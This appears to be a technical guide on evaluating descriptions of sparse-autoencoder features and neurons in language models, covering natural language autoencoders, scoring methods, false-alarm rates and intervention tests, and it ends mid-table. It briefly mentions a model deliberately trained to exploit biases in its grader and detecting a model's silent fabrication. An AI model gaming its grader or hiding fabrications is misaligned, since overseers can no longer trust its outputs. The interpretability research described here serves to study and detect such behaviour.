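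Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is high on apologetic words, and the second is positive when the model is about to refuse a request and negative when it is about to help. The activation on "Unfortunately" is (0.8, 0.6), and strengthening this activation makes a refusal more likely. Three descriptions of it begin with "apologetic words" and differ in what follows. There are two reconstructors. One responds only to whether the description mentions refusal, while the other also distinguishes "more likely" from "less likely".

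| What follows "apologetic words" | Error, first reconstructor | Error, second reconstructor |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| "makes a refusal more likely" (true) | 0 | 0 |
| "makes a refusal less likely" (false) | 0 | 1.44 |

With the first reconstructor, the false claim about the effect scores as well as the true one, and both score better than the description that makes no claim about it. Training would therefore favour a false claim over no claim. With the second reconstructor, the false claim fails because its wording leads to a different activation, (0.8, −0.6). So reconstruction can catch a false claim about effects only if its wording leads to a different activation.

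Even the second reconstructor doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true. It is trained alongside the verbalizer, so the two could learn to use "less likely" for every activation like this one and "more likely" for the opposite kind. The reconstructions would then be perfect even though every claim about effects was false. The warm start makes such a swap unlikely, but detecting it would require an intervention, such as strengthening the activation and counting refusals.

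Some evidence from real NLAs supports the objection. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar pair of models. Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev took the high figure mainly as confirmation that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good.

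Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim on a related subject did more damage than deleting an unrelated false claim, which Šekrst and Geld take as a sign that reconstruction depends on how close a claim is to the subject, not on whether it is true. Both trends were noisy, and all the claims were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test claims about what an activation does.

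One possible reply is that editing a description can change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of the carrot line and made matching changes elsewhere in it. They reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then ended its couplet with the new rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld answer that this evidence came from the steering, and that a wrong description would have scored just as well if it produced the same reconstruction. That seems right, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat NLA descriptions as hypotheses to check by other methods. The remaining dispute is about claims that have no decisive check, such as whether a model privately believes that it is being tested.

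*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) comes closest to a reply from the method's developers, as Mossing also worked on the original NLAs. Bazzani and Mossing test NLAs on tasks such as catching a model's silent fabrication, and extend the method to reduce false claims. Results on every test improved early in training, but long training could make some worse. This fits the objection, since longer training can improve reconstruction without making the descriptions more useful.

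SAEVerbalizer doesn't train on reconstruction, so the objection doesn't apply to it directly. But its training descriptions came from texts that activate each feature, so there is no more reason to think its output explains what a feature does. This matters most when a feature's effect doesn't match the texts that activate it, as with the feature that is active on business text and promotes words about war.

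### When to use this approach

For a dictionary of 262,000 features, SAEVerbalizer would generate at most 3.9 million tokens. An NLA verbalizer, at about 500 tokens per description, would generate 131 million. An explainer given forty 32-token examples per feature would have to process 335 million tokens of input, and someone would first have to run the model on a large body of text to find those examples.

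These numbers overstate the saving, because most of the cost is in scoring, which still requires texts and activations. The verbalizer also has to be trained. Training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, not counting the warm start, and training SAEVerbalizer requires filtered descriptions already written from examples. The approach is therefore most useful for drafting the first descriptions for a large dictionary, especially if a trained verbalizer for that layer already exists.

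A more distinctive use of the verbalizer is describing rare and dead features, which have a direction even if nobody has found a text that activates them. The verbalizer's draft can suggest texts to try. If one activates the feature, it becomes the entry's first real example. Otherwise, the draft should stay out of the search index, because nobody has shown that the verbalizer is reliable on such features.

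The approach can also help when the relevant text is unavailable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in its grading system, partly with documents about an invented Oxford study. They trained an NLA on general text without those documents, and its descriptions still mentioned the biases and sometimes named the study. An SAE trained on general text had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the broader idea. An NLA trained on a later layer also missed the broader idea.

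That NLA started as a copy of the model under study, so its weights already contained some information about the study. This probably helped, but it also means that a verbalizer can add information that isn't in the vector. A cataloguer can get some idea of the risk by giving the verbalizer random directions as well as real features. If the random directions get equally specific descriptions, a specific description is no evidence that the feature has a clear meaning. The entry for a draft description should list the verbalizer and layer used and mark the description as untested until it has passed tests on new text and, for any claim about effects, an intervention.

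## Scoring a description against activations

A scorer model uses a description of what activates a feature to predict the feature's activations on texts that the explainer never saw. The score measures how well these predictions match the recorded activations. A low score can result from a bad description, but also from a feature with no simple pattern, a weak scorer or a sample of texts that happens to be unrepresentative. A high score can also mislead, mainly when the active and inactive texts are too easy to tell apart.

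### Predicting the activation on every token

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced this kind of test and applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 first wrote a description from a neuron's activations on sample texts. One description, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, was "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". With only the description to go on, GPT-4 then simulated the neuron by predicting its activation on each token of a text. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted activations s and the true activations a:

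score = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)

Here s̄ and ā are the averages. Only the pattern counts, so predictions that are all twice too high still score 1.

Over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. According to OpenAI's post of the same title, most of the well-described neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4 did not understand many of the interesting ones. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a set of notes on such methods, gives an average score of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10. Bills and colleagues also searched that layer for high-scoring directions that mix several neurons, and these averaged 0.718. Because they chose the directions for their high scores, the result shows that easily described directions exist but does not show that the model uses them.

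Larger explainers wrote slightly better descriptions, but GPT-4's were still worse than people's. Larger simulators also did better, though still not as well as people. Scores fell sharply as the model under study got bigger, possibly because later layers are harder to describe. Scores rose when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its description to fit the results, and when the researchers trained models with a different activation function.

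OpenAI acknowledges that a high score only shows that the description correlates with the neuron's activations, and that this correlation may fail on unusual text. A high score also doesn't show what the neuron does. A neuron that is active on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences.

### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

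Precision is the share of a description's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of the feature's activations that the description predicts. EleutherAI illustrates the difference with a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Take three texts: "Please don't stop now", "I won't stop talking" and "The bus will stop here soon". Suppose the feature is equally strong in the first two, each word is one token, and the simulator predicts a fixed strength wherever the description applies.

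| Description | Precision | Recall | Simulation score, all three texts | Simulation score, active texts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 67% | 100% | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 100% | 50% | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without the sentence about the bus, the broad description scores as well as the right one. Simulation therefore favours recall when most of the test texts activate the neuron. Researchers usually add random texts to the strongest examples, but random texts rarely contain "stop", so they rarely expose the mistake. Bills and colleagues noticed overly broad descriptions in their own results. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests those descriptions against a stricter standard, under which a neuron should activate on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others.

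### Four cheaper scores

An SAE feature is inactive on nearly every token, so a description mostly predicts whether the feature is active at all. Paulo and colleagues therefore treat a description as a classifier that separates texts that activate the feature from texts that don't, and propose four ways to test it.

Two scoring methods are detection and fuzzing, where the scorer judges five texts at a time. In fuzzing, a text counts as correct only if every marked token fits the description. On Neuronpedia, the inactive texts in a fuzzing test have random tokens marked, in the same proportion as in the active texts.

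Surprisal uses a model that has had no instruction training, and measures how much the description helps it to predict the text:

value = log p(text | description) − log p(text | "Various unrelated sentences")

The score is the AUROC of this value, meaning the probability that a random active text gets a higher value than a random inactive one. Guessing gives 0.5. Embedding scoring also uses AUROC, but its value is the similarity between the vectors that a small model produces for the description and the text.

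Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of how well 81 descriptions fitted a total of 700 texts.

| Score | What the scorer has to judge | Rank correlation with human ratings | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | strength on every token | 0.60 | excessive breadth, if few inactive texts are similar |
| Fuzzing | whether the marked tokens fit | 0.69 | wrong or missing context |
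| Detection | whether the text activates the feature | 0.59 | which token is active |
| Surprisal | how predictable the text becomes | 0.34 | patterns that barely affect predictability |
| Embedding | similarity in meaning | 0.32 | grammatical patterns |

The ratings concern the fit between a description and a text, so agreement with them probably says little about false alarms.

These gaps are clearest in features on which the scores disagree. Paulo and colleagues' description of verbs that link a subject to additional information scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer classified a marked "is" as correct, but only 0.43 on detection, because such verbs occur in almost any text. A description of web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. A marked link is easy to tell from other marked text, but a simulator has to predict which parts of the link activate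 the feature. For a feature active on "plus", a description of logical operators and conjunctions scored 0.73 on simulation and 0.43 on embedding, since sentences containing "plus" needn't resemble that description.

A catalogue entry should therefore have at least a fuzzing score and a detection score. Embedding is more useful for a first sort of a large dictionary because it costs about $50 per 100,000 features, less than a tenth of the price of detection.

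### False alarms on rare features

Paulo and colleagues tested each description on 100 active and 100 inactive texts. Suppose a scorer labels 85 of the active texts and 15 of the inactive ones as active. Its accuracy and precision on this balanced test are both 85%.

Now suppose the feature is active in one passage out of 1,000. A million passages include 1,000 active ones, of which the scorer finds 850. It also accepts 15% of the other 999,000, which is 149,850 false alarms. Only 850 of its 150,700 positive calls are right, or about 0.6%. In general,

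precision = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

where h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the share of passages that activate the feature. The balanced test sets b at one half.

This value of b is realistic, since most features in the study by Paulo and colleagues were active in less than 0.1% of the data. For half of the positive calls to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.085%, which is too low to measure with 100 inactive texts. If a test produced no false alarms in 100 texts, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, and with the same 85% hit rate, fewer than 3% of the positive calls would be right.

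How much this matters depends on the use. Someone who reads "web addresses" in an attribution graph already knows the feature is active there, so false alarms elsewhere do little harm. But someone who uses the description to estimate how often a feature is active in a model's everyday traffic could be wrong by a factor of more than 100. An entry that gives the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the feature's frequency lets both readers work out what they need. Some of the false alarms may be the scorer's mistakes, which a better description wouldn't prevent.

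### Harder negatives and separate models

Even a vague description can exclude random inactive texts. A harder test uses inactive texts that resemble the active ones, like those Ma and colleagues used to revise descriptions. Paulo and colleagues suggest finding such texts through other features in the dictionary with similar decoder directions.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ran both kinds of test with two language models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B. Each model described features and scored the other's descriptions. Using separate models is a useful precaution, because a model might understand its own odd phrasing better than another reader would. For 100 random features from a standard dictionary for each of eight models, the average AUROC was:

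| Explainer | Scorer | Random inactive texts | Inactive texts that activate a similar feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.76 | 0.68 |

When Qwen wrote the descriptions, using the harder texts cut the margin above chance by more than a third, and the apparent advantage of having Qwen write them disappeared.

These choices can change a study's conclusion. Delisle and Tan's main subject is a small number of very large activations, which make a single direction account for most of the variance in many models. Dictionaries trained on the same model rebuild that direction from different features each time. As a remedy, the researchers removed the direction before training, then checked whether the 100 most important features had become easier to describe. For GPT-2 they got:

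| Explainer | Inactive texts | Standard dictionary | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | random | 0.470 | 0.727 |
| Mistral | random | 0.665 | 0.715 |
| Qwen | similar | 0.411 | 0.633 |
| Mistral | similar | 0.629 | 0.619 |

A study could report a dramatic improvement or none, depending on whether it used only the first row or only the last. In Pythia-1.4B, by contrast, the remedy raised the score in all four conditions. Swapping the two models changes the explainer and the scorer at once, so it can't show whether Qwen described the GPT-2 features poorly or Mistral applied the descriptions badly. Testing each explainer with each scorer would separate these possibilities.

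### Similar texts that leave the feature inactive

Sometimes the description summarizes the examples fairly, but the feature itself is unreliable. A feature whose examples all mention watermelons may be inactive on many other sentences about watermelons. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines sensitivity as the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to its activating examples. This definition treats the feature as a detector for a concept. If we instead treat the description as a predictor of the feature's activations, low sensitivity appears as low precision, because the description applies to texts on which the feature is inactive.

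Tian and colleagues measured a feature's sensitivity without using descriptions, because a failure could otherwise come from either the description or the feature. They collected 15 short texts that activated each feature and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new ones with the same properties. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate the feature. In early trials, they also gave GPT-4.1-mini an automatically generated description of the feature, but this made the new texts less likely to activate it, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

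One study sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. It removed rare features and those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples, which left 2,061. Most had good sensitivity, but of the 1,347 with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts that should have activated them, and 23 on at most a fifth. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.24. An ordinary test gives the description "watermelons" a high score even if the feature misses most mentions of watermelons, because the random inactive texts used in the test seldom mention them.

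To check whether the new texts were simply poor imitations, people did a blind comparison of 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's real examples. They rated 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% for genuine activating texts, and called only one unrelated. The low sensitivity therefore seems real, though the filtering excluded 79% of the sampled features and probably favoured simple ones.

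Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries got wider, across seven types of SAE. Feature absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity, and it is also more common in wide dictionaries. A cataloguer who finds a feature with a good score and low sensitivity should keep the description but add that the feature activates on only some of the texts that match the description.

### Delphi, an agent and human experts

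Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a project from the autumn 2025 round of the SPAR research programme, asked whether more careful investigation leads to better scores. They began with Delphi, EleutherAI's library for the pipeline that Paulo and colleagues developed, and checked its descriptions of the first 50 features in a layer-20 dictionary for Gemma-2-2B. A good description had to cover most activations in one or two brief sentences, hold up on edge cases, have clear limits, and state any clear effect on the output. By these criteria, 19 of the 50 failed:

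- Seven were too broad or too narrow. Parkhamchuk and Payne call this a sensitivity failure, although it is a fault in the description, whereas Tian and colleagues measure a property of the feature.
- Seven described the input of a feature that was better explained by its output.
- Two were false. One called a feature a detector for short substrings when it responded to tokens ending in "u".
- Three were unclear or too long. One used 89 words to list days and time ranges, and the researchers' own version needed 14.

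The failure rate is 38%, with a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points. It also depends on the judgment of the people who set the criteria.

They then built an agent from Claude Haiku 4.5, which also wrote and scored the Delphi descriptions. The agent could look up weaker activations and promoted tokens, write texts to test or refute its hypothesis, steer the model, and score its own drafts. It cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. It corrected some of Delphi's mistakes, such as a description that credited the preposition "on" when the feature responded to nouns about television. Finally, interpretability experts wrote descriptions with Neuronpedia's tools, testing prompts and steering the features. On the 27 features with descriptions from all three sources, the average scores were:

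| Measure | Experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features with the best score | 1 | 13 | 13 |

(The project's summary compares 58% for the experts with 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. The last two are averages over all three tests, so the matching figure for the experts is 67.6%.)

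The scores may penalise good descriptions. For a feature active on "so far", "thus far" and "to date", one expert listed all three phrases and specified which word in each was active. That description scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. A text containing "so far" fits both descriptions, and few random texts contain any of the phrases, so the two should have scored about the same. The scorer must have had trouble applying the longer one. Another expert correctly explained that a feature predicts a word related to applications. That explanation scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the feature's input scored 85.5%.

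The agent's behaviour fits this reading too. It rarely steered the model, because descriptions of a feature's output didn't raise its score. On one feature it tried 45 rewordings, trying to gain two more percentage points, without investigating further. Both the agent and Delphi did worse than a simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring description.

The other reading, which Parkhamchuk and Payne think their results weakly support, is that many features have no clean description to find. A feature's strongest examples often suggest a clear pattern, while the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of its activations, are much noisier. The researchers grouped the features by the share of total activation that falls on the most common token:

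| Share on the most common token | Features | Best of the three sources | Experts | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 0.5 | 5 | 91.6% | 70.0% | 89.5% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 89.3% | 70.2% | 87.2% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 79.0% | 67.0% | 77.6% |
| below 0.1 | 5 | 76.7% | 59.5% | 76.2% |

Untidy features would explain why even the best scores fall from 91.6% to 76.7% down the table, but not why the experts scored so far below Delphi on the same features, especially in the top row, where a single token accounts for at least half of the activation. A faulty score, or a scorer that handles qualifications badly, explains that gap better. The embedding results support this, because the experts nearly matched the other two on the one test that doesn't require a language model to apply the description as a rule. But the experts may have made mistakes too. One of their descriptions scored 30.5% on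 detection, well below guessing, so it led the scorer towards the wrong texts, even though it did well when people tested it by hand.

These results come from 27 features in one dictionary, scored by one small model, and three of the four groups had five features each. A better test would have people predict activations from both sets of descriptions. If they did better with the experts' descriptions, the problem would be the automatic scores. Human descriptions don't always do worse on automatic tests, since they beat GPT-4's in the simulation study by Bills and colleagues.

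### A network that has learned nothing

People sometimes take a good score as evidence that a dictionary has found something the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. In some copies, they replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance. In others, they kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the rest. They also used the models' weights from before training.

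As a further control, they ran the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token occurred. Llama 3.1 70B described and scored 100 features from each SAE.

For the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. For the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had likewise found that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

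Even a random network turns each word into a consistent pattern of activations, so an SAE can find a feature that "Tuesday" accurately describes. A high score for that description is correct, but it doesn't show that the model learned anything about Tuesdays.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in the kind of feature. If pₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy

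H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

is 0 for a feature that is active on only one token and 3 for one spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. The randomised models had lower entropy, and it did not rise in the same way. Entropy is a crude measure of abstraction, since the noise control scored high on it with no abstract features at all, but together with the fuzzing score it separates cases that neither separates alone.

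An untrained SAE on a trained model is a weaker control that would have missed the problem. Paulo and colleagues found that its median fuzzing score was only 0.55. Beating that control shows that training the dictionary made a difference, but not that training the model did. Checking whether features recur across seeds is a better complement, because the SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on a random GPT-2 had hardly any stable features.

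### Scoring without a description

If a feature scores badly, it helps to know whether any description could have scored well. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) presents two tests that don't use a description. In intruder detection, a person or a language model picks out the one text that doesn't belong among several activating examples. Example embedding scoring uses a small embedding model to check whether a text resembles the activating examples more than the inactive ones.

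People's scores on the intruder test correlated with a language model's at 0.84, so the model can do most of this scoring. Scores from the faster embedding version correlated with people's at only 0.48. In both tests, strong activations were easier to distinguish than weak ones.

The correlation between people's intruder scores and ordinary description scores was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection. If people can easily spot the intruder but the description scores badly, the description is probably worth another attempt. If people can't spot the intruder, the feature may have no pattern that a reader would recognise, and its entry can say so. When the intruder is a random text, the test has the same weakness as the others, because people can pick out the one sentence that isn't about fruit without noticing that the rest are about watermelons. The test also can't reveal a clear pattern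 in the feature's output.

### Checking labels against known answers

Vision models allow a check that is hard to do for language, because researchers can use images whose contents they already know. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) adapted the detection test to images. GPT-4.1 wrote a label for each concept, then judged which images the label fitted from a set of up to 100 active and 100 inactive ones.

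Harder negatives helped less here, at least for writing labels. For SAE features from synthetic faces, labels written with random contrast images had an average F1 score of 65.9%, compared with 58.6% or 59.7% for labels written with close neighbours, depending on how the researchers chose the neighbours. They attribute the drop to a shortage of real images that differ only in the relevant concept. Using generated images to isolate the concept raised the score to 67.2% on faces, where a program can remove a hat or glasses. It lowered scores on tissue slides and satellite images, where it is unclear how an image should look with only the concept, such as open water, removed.

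Human checks remain the standard for vision labels, and better study design has made them cheaper. *Beyond Top Activations* reports a crowdsourced study of neuron labels that cost $2,160, or $2.16 per neuron-label pair, compared with about $90,000 for a conventional design. The study saved money by sampling images more efficiently than uniform sampling does and by combining ratings more carefully than a majority vote does. An automatic evaluation with an image-text model had only about 15% more error than the human study.

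Meissen and colleagues knew the correct label in advance for some face attributes, such as those recorded when the images were made. They trained a linear probe for each of these attributes and scored the true label against the probe's output. The true labels scored 88.2%, and labels from the automatic pipeline scored 85.2% with random contrast images and 87.5% with generated ones. The true labels scored below 100% partly because the probes don't match the attributes perfectly. SAE features come without a correct label, so a cataloguer can't tell how far below 100% the best possible description of a feature would score.

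## Testing a description by intervening on the feature

A description can predict perfectly when a feature is active and still be wrong about what the feature does. Suppose features A and B are always active together, at the same strength, and the model refuses a request whenever they are strong, but later layers use only B. The description "makes the model refuse" fits A's activations on every text, but ablating A doesn't change the output. If later layers used only A instead, every recorded activation and output would be the same, but ablating A would stop the refusals. Running the model on more text can't distinguish these cases, so testing the description requires changing A and checking the output.

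*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that if an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary on their own, ordinary data can't determine the size or even the sign of its effect without further assumptions about the model. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method selected 39 features as relevant to the task. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

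### Observing and intervening

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked machine-written descriptions of 300 GPT-2 XL neurons for this problem. They chose descriptions with simulation scores of at least 0.8 and tested each one in two ways.

In the observational test, GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fitted a description and put each one in a sentence. On average, the neurons were active on 64% of these words and phrases. A neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Only 50% of the strings that activated a neuron fitted its description. These results had almost no correlation with the simulation scores (−0.1), although the sample included only high-scoring neurons, which would weaken any correlation.

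For the intervention test, Huang and colleagues used tasks that depend on the described concept, such as completing "The year after Y is". They ran the model on one year, recorded the neuron's activation, and inserted it into a run on a different year. If the neuron carries the year, the second run should give the first run's answer. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their descriptions.

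A swap may fail because the description is wrong, or because many neurons encode the year together and changing one is not enough. Huang and colleagues doubt that single neurons are the right unit of analysis, and other researchers have since swapped whole groups of features.

### The test in order

Take a feature named "say Austin". A full test of that name has six steps:

1. State the predicted effect. "Ablating this feature will lower the score of 'Austin' on prompts where it is active" can turn out false, whereas "this feature is related to Texas" hardly can. The test prompts should be ones that nobody used to write the description.
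2. Choose a strength. The feature's highest recorded activation is a sensible reference point, because much higher values put the model in a state that it never reaches by itself.
3. Ablate or steer. Ablation tests whether the model needs the feature, and steering tests whether the feature can produce the effect.
4. Do the same to random features with similar activations, or to random directions with the same strength.
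5. Check that the model still writes coherent text.
6. Correct for the number of features tried.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a correction to its ablation method. The original version erased everything along a feature's direction, including what other features contributed there. The corrected version subtracts only the feature's own contribution, which is its activation multiplied by its direction.

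### Scoring a description of an effect

Paulo and colleagues turned the comparison between a description and an effect into a number, the intervention score. The model writes one continuation of a prompt normally and another with the intervention. A scorer model reads each continuation and assigns a probability to the description z:

score = average of [log p(z | text with intervention) − log p(z | normal text)]

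If the description has a probability of 0.02 after the normal text and 0.08 after the text produced with the intervention, that prompt contributes the natural log of 4, or about 1.39, to the score. A score near zero means the intervention did not make the description fit the text any better.

A very strong intervention can make the model produce the same few words every time, and those words are easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare scores only between interventions of equal strength, measured by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the intervention. As controls, they used features from an untrained dictionary and descriptions assigned at random. Both scored lower than real features with their own descriptions.

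Intervention scoring can identify features that have a clear effect but look uninterpretable from the texts that activate them. For example, the feature that makes Gemma 2 9B write about reputation has a detection score of only 0.60. Across features, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. This is a reason to try an intervention before recording a low-scoring feature as having no pattern, although a low fuzzing score is only weak evidence that the intervention will have an effect.

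The researchers wrote new descriptions for this experiment based on the features' effects, so the experiment doesn't test whether descriptions of the input also predict the output. The score also doesn't require coherent text, so garbled text full of words about reputation could still make "reputation" look like an excellent description.

### One feature at five strengths

People often check a label by steering the feature once, at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) show how this can mislead in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. They studied a feature of Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, that they had labelled "AI self-disclaimer". The feature activated most strongly on answers that began with phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but".

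They asked the model eight questions about its identity, such as "Are you sentient?", and sampled 12 answers to each at five strengths. That gave 96 answers per strength:

| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers that a standard check called broken | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

The left half of the table fits the label, since suppressing the feature removed disclaimers. The right half doesn't fit, because strengthening a disclaimer feature should produce at least as many disclaimers, but they became rarer and then vanished. At +500 the model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, with lines such as "I am deep in contemplation and introspection". Words typical of that voice rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per hundred.

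The standard check looks for very short answers and for words or characters repeated many times in a row, so it misses answers that recycle the same phrases. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore also counted an answer as intact only if it repeated no five-token sequence and its words were varied enough. At +500, only 12 of the 96 answers were intact, compared with 89 at zero. The change of voice is real, but most of the text that shows it is degraded. The degradation is less surprising given that +500 is about 60% of the average length of the activations during the model's answers.

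Their clearest example is feature 3997 in Gemma-2-2B, which they labelled as a disclaimer combined with comparisons to humans. When they set the feature's strength to −200, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, as expected from the label. But the model also called itself "we" in every answer, up from 5.6%, which the label gave no reason to expect. At this strength, 88.9% of the answers were intact, and their vocabulary was almost as varied as normal.

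At +1000, another Qwen feature, labelled "metaphysical questions", produced loops or nonsense in 88.9% of answers. Only 1.4% of answers contained philosophical vocabulary, which could be mistaken for a second change of voice without the coherence check.

Nobody knows how common such changes are. The researchers ran an automatic screen on the 50 top-ranked Qwen features, and it flagged one, which they rejected after reading the text. The screen also missed the disclaimer feature, so its result is weak evidence of the true rate. The labels came from the study's own prompts, and a broader collection of text might have revealed the philosophical voice without steering. An entry based on these tests should read "reduces disclaimers when suppressed", list the strengths tested, and not imply that the feature controls disclaimers at every strength.

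### Comparing with random features

Any large change to the activations can damage the output, so a drop in the predicted behaviour is weak evidence for the description without a control. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed the disclaimer feature along with two labelled "philosophy-of-mind" and "wonder/cosmos". Suppressing only one of the three at −500 left a recipe for tomato soup intact, but when they suppressed all three, some recipes had codes such as "Vc. 100+" in place of ingredients and quantities.

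These codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers. They appeared in 6 of 2,400 answers with 50 random directions, at a strength that distorted the activations about as much, and in none of 360 answers with five other sets of three features. But the random directions also reduced the text's variety by about a third, so a control should show whether the feature causes a particular kind of damage, not just whether it causes damage.

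The recipes also show that an ablation with no effect can be misleading, because other features may compensate for the missing one. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, suppressing one feature did about as much damage as suppressing three when it was suppressed hard enough to cause the same overall distortion. The size of the change explains that result just as well as compensation does.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled ablations on a much larger scale. A single-token feature responds to one word and its variants, so there is little dispute about its description. The researchers found these features by looking for decoder directions close to one token's embedding. They ablated each feature wherever it was active in 4,096 passages and recorded the change in that token's score as the next token. The control was a random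 feature from the same dictionary whose average activation was within a factor of two of the tested feature's.

The ablation tests covered 208 layers in seven combinations of model and dictionary. In 178 of those layers, ablating the single-token features lowered the token's score significantly more than ablating the controls did.

This result applies to whole layers, and a layer can pass the test even if many of its features have little effect. Across 26,594 features, ablation changed the token's score by more than 0.1 for 58% of number features but only 13% of content-noun features. A drop of 0.1 lowers a token's odds by about 10%. So the entry for a "doctor" feature can't cite the layer's result as evidence that this feature matters. The test also measures only the feature's effect on the chance that "doctor" comes next, but the feature may mainly help the model write sensibly about a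 doctor it has just mentioned.

Effects on the output can also understate what early features do. In Gemma-2-2B, ablations in late layers changed the token's score 13 to 30 times as much as those in early layers. But early ablations disrupted the layers after them roughly 7 to 16 times as much as late ablations did.

Cho and colleagues also argue that a feature's importance depends on the dictionary. After an ablation, the token kept roughly its original rank within the same layer for 96% to 98% of features in LlamaScope, a public collection of dictionaries for Llama models, compared with 62% to 71% for most of the Gemma dictionaries. This comparison changes the model as well as the dictionary, so either could explain the difference. A better comparison used 627 pairs of features that respond to the same token in the same Gemma model but come from different dictionaries. The BatchTopK features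 still had larger effects on later layers than the Gemma Scope ones. A cataloguer who copies a description from one dictionary to another should therefore repeat the intervention test instead of copying its result.

### When ablation and steering disagree

In a real model, nobody knows for certain which features a dictionary should contain. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) uses a toy model in which the answer is known. The model compresses 32 inputs into 8 numbers and learns to keep 22 of them. Bal trained two SAEs on those 8 numbers, a good one with 4 active features at a time and a poor one with 13. Bal then matched each of the 22 inputs to the SAE feature with the most similar direction, and presented each input by itself to see what the matched feature did.

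In the first run, 17 of the 22 matched features in the poor SAE were never active when their input was present. The abstract gives this as 77% of the features that passed the usual bar, a cosine similarity of 0.90, but only one of the 17 had passed it. The second run, with stricter control over randomness, gives fairer figures:

| SAE | Matches with a cosine of at least 0.90 | Never active for their input |
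|---|---|---|
| Good | 22 of 22 | 2 (9%) |
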